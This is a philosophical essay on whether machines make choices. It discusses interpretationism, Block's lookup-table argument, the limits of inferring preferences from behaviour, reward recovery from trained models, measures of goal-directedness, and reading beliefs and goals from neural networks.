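Every day, most people use a method that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*. Someone who takes this stance towards a chess program ignores its code. They assume that it wants to win and knows the position, work out the best move, and expect the program to play it.

*Interpretationism* turns this method into a theory of what beliefs and desires are. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it is rational and has them, whether or not any particular part of the system corresponds to a belief. The argument for extending this view to choice goes roughly as follows.

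1. People attribute beliefs and desires to one another without looking inside anyone's head.
2. These attributions are justified because they explain behaviour well, and far more economically than an account of every nerve and muscle.
3. An attribution that succeeds in this way is true.
4. To choose is to act on one's beliefs and desires.

On one view, a machine chooses if attributing beliefs and desires to it works as well as attributing them to people. Most of the dispute is about whether predicting behaviour well shows that these attributions are true. Milton Friedman could have accepted that they predict well and still treated them as an as-if model, like the equations that predict his billiard player's shots even though the player never solves them. Daniel Dennett defended a stronger claim in "Real Patterns" (1991), arguing that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description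 than listing every item, even if that description gets some items wrong. For example, saying that a chess program is trying to win allows a shorter description of a thousand of its games than listing every move.

Lederman and Mahowald think language models sometimes invent names and use them to refer to new things. This is hard to explain if a model only passes on other people's meanings, as a photocopier does, but beliefs and intentions would explain it. They conclude that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should count these cases as evidence that language models have beliefs and intentions. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that if people produced similar text, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative answers, and asks whether the same is true of the models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models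 are Meaningless*, argue that models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaningful language requires.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The best-known argument for the process view, that inner workings matter, is in the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever.

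Block first made the view he opposed as strong as he could. Defining intelligence as the ability to convince a human judge would be a mistake, because people are easily fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines, responded to key words such as "father" with stock questions, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore considered a stricter definition, under which a system is intelligent if it would respond sensibly to any series of remarks, including ones that nobody ever makes.

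Block imagined a machine that always responds sensibly in an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers have written out every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are all sensible. The machine finds one that begins with what has been typed so far and prints the next line. The only thinking involved was the programmers' when they wrote the list. If Block is right that this machine has no intelligence, then sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence.

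Block's argument is about thought, so it applies to choice only if choosing involves some thought about the options, which is plausible. In another of his examples, which is closer to choice, the same movements might be a throw if they had one mental cause and a dance to get ants off if they had another. Someone who saw only the movements would not know what the person was doing.

### A thermostat, a lookup table and a chess program

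| System | Does attributing goals help to predict it? | What happens inside |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, but a one-line rule does just as well | A switch responds to temperature |
| Lookup table of chess moves | Yes, as much as for the program it copies | The table supplies a stored move |
| Chess program that searches | Yes, and few other methods are practical | The program compares possible continuations |

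The thermostat is awkward for interpretationists because "it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is 18" correctly predicts that the heating will come on. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and Dennett treated the difference between a thermostat and a person as one of degree. Another reply is that "the heating is on only when the sensor is below 20 degrees" makes the same predictions more simply, so beliefs and desires add nothing. Even if someone holds a warm cup against the sensor, both descriptions predict that the heating will go off.

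The lookup machine is a harder case, because no simple rule predicts its replies. An interpretationist can accept that it has beliefs and desires, or point out that nobody could build it. If the other person could say any of 1,000 things at each of 30 turns, the list would need 10⁹⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block needs only a machine that is possible in principle, since his claim is about what intelligence is. But a real program that responds sensibly across an enormous range of situations must be doing something more compact than looking up whole conversations, although we can't tell what from its behaviour.

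A third reply credits the programmers with the conversation, as if the machine were a man reciting love poetry that a friend is whispering to him. This is probably the most natural reply, but it concedes a good deal to the process view, because finding out that someone is whispering means finding out where the words come from.

The chess program is a hard case for the process view, because anyone who holds that view has to specify which inner workings are good enough for choosing. Requiring the program to work as people do would be too strict. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent. Block rules out some processes but does not require any particular one.

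That answer is reasonable but leaves many cases undecided. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied uses neither a list of positions nor a separate search program, and Block's argument doesn't settle whether the network's kind of look-ahead is enough. One way to proceed is to require evidence about both a system's internal workings and its behavior. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine language models' internal representations and their dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, but a system could represent the world without wanting anything.

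### One action, opposite desires

Even if a machine has desires, its behaviour may not show what they are. Block describes an old objection to defining desires by behaviour. Someone who wants an ice cream will not take one if they think it is a tube of axle grease. People's actions depend on both their beliefs and their desires, so different combinations of the two can lead to the same action.

This problem also arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a computer observes behaviour and tries to work out the reward behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, which says how good each outcome is for the chooser, and a planner p, which turns that reward into behaviour, mistakes included. If the observed policy is π, then

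p(R) = π

This is one equation with two unknowns. Suppose someone always takes tea when offered tea or coffee.

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Drink taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward | Tea |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward | Tea |
| 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | Tea |

A person who chooses tea may like it, may dislike it and always choose what they like least, or may not care. An assistant that acted on the second explanation would take the tea away.

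A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R always act alike, because the option with the highest R is also the one with the lowest −R. Offering more drinks therefore cannot tell them apart, whereas the adding and tie-break programs disagreed once the flats varied enough. The problem remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

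Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. One measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. By this measure, maximising R and minimising −R are about equally simple, since changing one into the other takes only a couple of minus signs. This assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the right answer has a very short name.

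A preference for simplicity can even favour the wrong explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and one that describes the behaviour and assumes the person wants nothing contains little else. A realistic account also has to separate the person's wants from their mistakes. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An account of those people's preferences would have to include the size of each bias. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their result about R and −R, but offer only informal arguments that realistic accounts of people are far from the simplest.

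### Assumptions, internals and baselines

Interpretationists can dismiss the reluctant tea drinker immediately, because they attribute beliefs and desires on the assumption that the chooser is rational. Chalmers (2025) similarly suggests in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that part of having beliefs and desires is acting to bring about what one wants, given what one believes. On this view, a creature that always did what it "wanted" least would be misusing the word "want".

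But people are not perfectly rational, so researchers often assume that people usually choose the better option and sometimes make random mistakes, following the same logistic formula as for the two flats. If someone forgets their umbrella on nine rainy days out of ten, a researcher using this formula would infer that they value going without it about 2.2 points (ln 9) more than taking it, and so would mistake forgetfulness for a preference.

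Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake or a sensible thing to want, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share many such assumptions. Their judgements also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time.

Evidence from inside the chooser can help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the tens.

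Under the two explanations she has opposite desires, but a researcher could tell which is right from her decision procedure. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob to win. This works only if the researcher has correctly identified which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning. Researchers can easily get that wrong, as the mislabelled "6 plus 9" feature in Claude showed.

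With a trained model, researchers can also compare its behaviour with that of an earlier version. Developers often train a language model using a second network that scores replies according to what people are likely to prefer. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, tried to recover this hidden reward from the models before and after training. They assumed that

chance of a reply after training ∝ chance before × e^(reward / β)

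where β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier version. Suppose a model gives reply A 20 per cent of the time and reply B 80 per cent. After training, it gives each half the time. The odds of A against B have risen fourfold, so A's reward must be higher by β × ln 4, or about 1.4β.

A real model has too many possible replies for this calculation, so Beigi and colleagues trained another network to identify the trained model's reply when it was mixed with several from the earlier model. The network's scores served as the recovered reward. The researchers report a correlation of at least .89 with the true reward in all their tests. New models trained on the recovered reward also won about half of their comparisons with the originals.

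The earlier model helps because researchers know how training works. A reward of −R would mean that training had made lower-scoring replies more likely, but the software makes higher-scoring replies more likely. Nobody has a comparable record of how a person came to like tea.

Beigi and colleagues accept that different rewards can still produce the same model. Their method also reveals only what training changed. If the earlier model was already polite and training didn't change that, the recovered reward would give politeness no weight. A reward is also not necessarily something the model wants. Training that rewards long replies might give a model the habit of writing at length without giving it any aim to do so.

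### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for finding the goal that best explains a system's behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how strongly the behaviour indicates any goal. Their criterion, taken from Dennett, is how much better we can predict the system by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

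In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. For each level of success, the researchers use the most random behaviour that would get the cheese that often, so that they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. The score for a single decision is the average value of

ln(probability given to the actual move) − ln(1 / number of possible moves)

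If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average of the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that moved at random would score 0.

The measure succeeds if it separates behaviour aimed at an outcome from behaviour that reaches it by accident, and it passes some simple tests of this. A system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. In a small grid world, an agent's score fell as the researchers made its moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

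Scores add up across decisions, which makes different systems hard to compare. A thermostat that always made the better of two choices would score 0.69 per decision, or about 139 over 200 decisions. A perfect chess player with 30 legal moves and one best move each turn would score about 136 over a 40-move game. The thermostat's higher total reflects more evidence of a goal, not a more sophisticated goal.

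On MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, a lookup table would score the same as the chess program it copied. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because they count avoiding an outcome as being directed at it. They note that a minus sign could distinguish avoidance from pursuit.

Researchers also have to decide which goals to consider. If we can choose any goal, we can describe any system that always acts the same way as having the goal of acting that way. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes would not be very informative. A low score may only mean that the researchers considered the wrong outcomes. Scores can also change with the situation, so two almost identical systems can score very differently if an early move leads them into different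 surroundings.

### Reading beliefs and goals from a network

Chalmers wants to use internal evidence to find a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it will rain, wanting it to rain or thinking there is a one-in-four chance of rain. This requires more than knowing which concepts are active in a network. If the active concepts in an AI system represent a bank refusing loans to members of some group, the system might believe that this often happens, or it might have it as a goal.

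Chalmers would count *thought logging* as success. A thought-logging system would list an AI's most relevant attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, the judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Ideally, the log would also show which attitudes led to which others, and the mechanisms behind them.

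The idea comes from a 1970s debate in which Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, while David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the person. Nobody has all those facts about a human being, but researchers can record nearly everything that happens in a neural network.

Researchers who record a system's internal states still need a theory of what those states mean. Most theories base a state's meaning on the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. In an experiment Chalmers discusses, researchers altered a language model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when asked which tower Rome has, it did not name the Eiffel Tower, so the change did not work like an ordinary belief.

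*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out four conditions for counting internal states as beliefs. The states should generally be accurate, fit together, appear across different subjects and help to produce the system's output. An altered state in one model helped to produce its output but did not fit well with the model's other statements about Rome. The paper argues that methods relying on internals are too fragile by themselves and need a basis in behaviour.

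Goals are even harder to read than beliefs. Researchers can train a probe to read a network's model of a board game because they can check the probe's answers against the actual board. They have no comparable independent record of what a system wants, and Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals without one. He expects the programme to take decades.

Even a complete log might not convince everyone that the system makes choices. Chalmers deliberately uses a broad notion of attitudes that doesn't require a mind, so even a thermostat can represent a temperature of 60 degrees and have a goal of 70. He thinks disputes over what counts as "really" believing are partly about words, but which systems can have which kinds of mental state is a further question.

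### What human choice requires

Some common reasons for denying that machines choose, such as inconsistent preferences and inaccurate explanations, apply to people too. People's preferences can change with the way a question is framed, and people can give reasons for choosing a face they had rejected if they are led to believe they chose it. Someone who misremembers why they took a job still chose to take it, and we don't usually conclude from such errors that people never choose.

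Chalmers makes a similar point about belief. A system that keeps giving the same wrong answer may have a false belief, but if its answer changes with the wording, it may be making different judgements at different times. Similarly, GPT-4o's choice between the car and $3,000 depended on their order, but we can infer little from this about its other preferences.

The standard philosophical account of agency offers a more promising requirement, that an agent can act in ways its goals and other mental states explain. Block's ant example suggests that those states must also cause the action. If someone's arm jerks while they happen to be thinking about throwing a ball, they haven't thrown it on purpose. Behaviour isn't always necessary either, since a paralysed person can want a glass of water without being able to reach for it.

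Such causes are often easier to test for in machines than in people. Researchers could edit a Sokoban network's planned route and watch the network go another way, but nobody can do that with a person's plan to change jobs. We accept that people choose partly because we know from our own experience what choosing is like and assume that others are similar. Someone who thinks a choice has to be conscious will not accept a high score for goal-directedness or a complete thought log as proof that a machine has made one. Chalmers says that inferring consciousness from a system's computations may also require a scientific theory of how such processes give rise to it.
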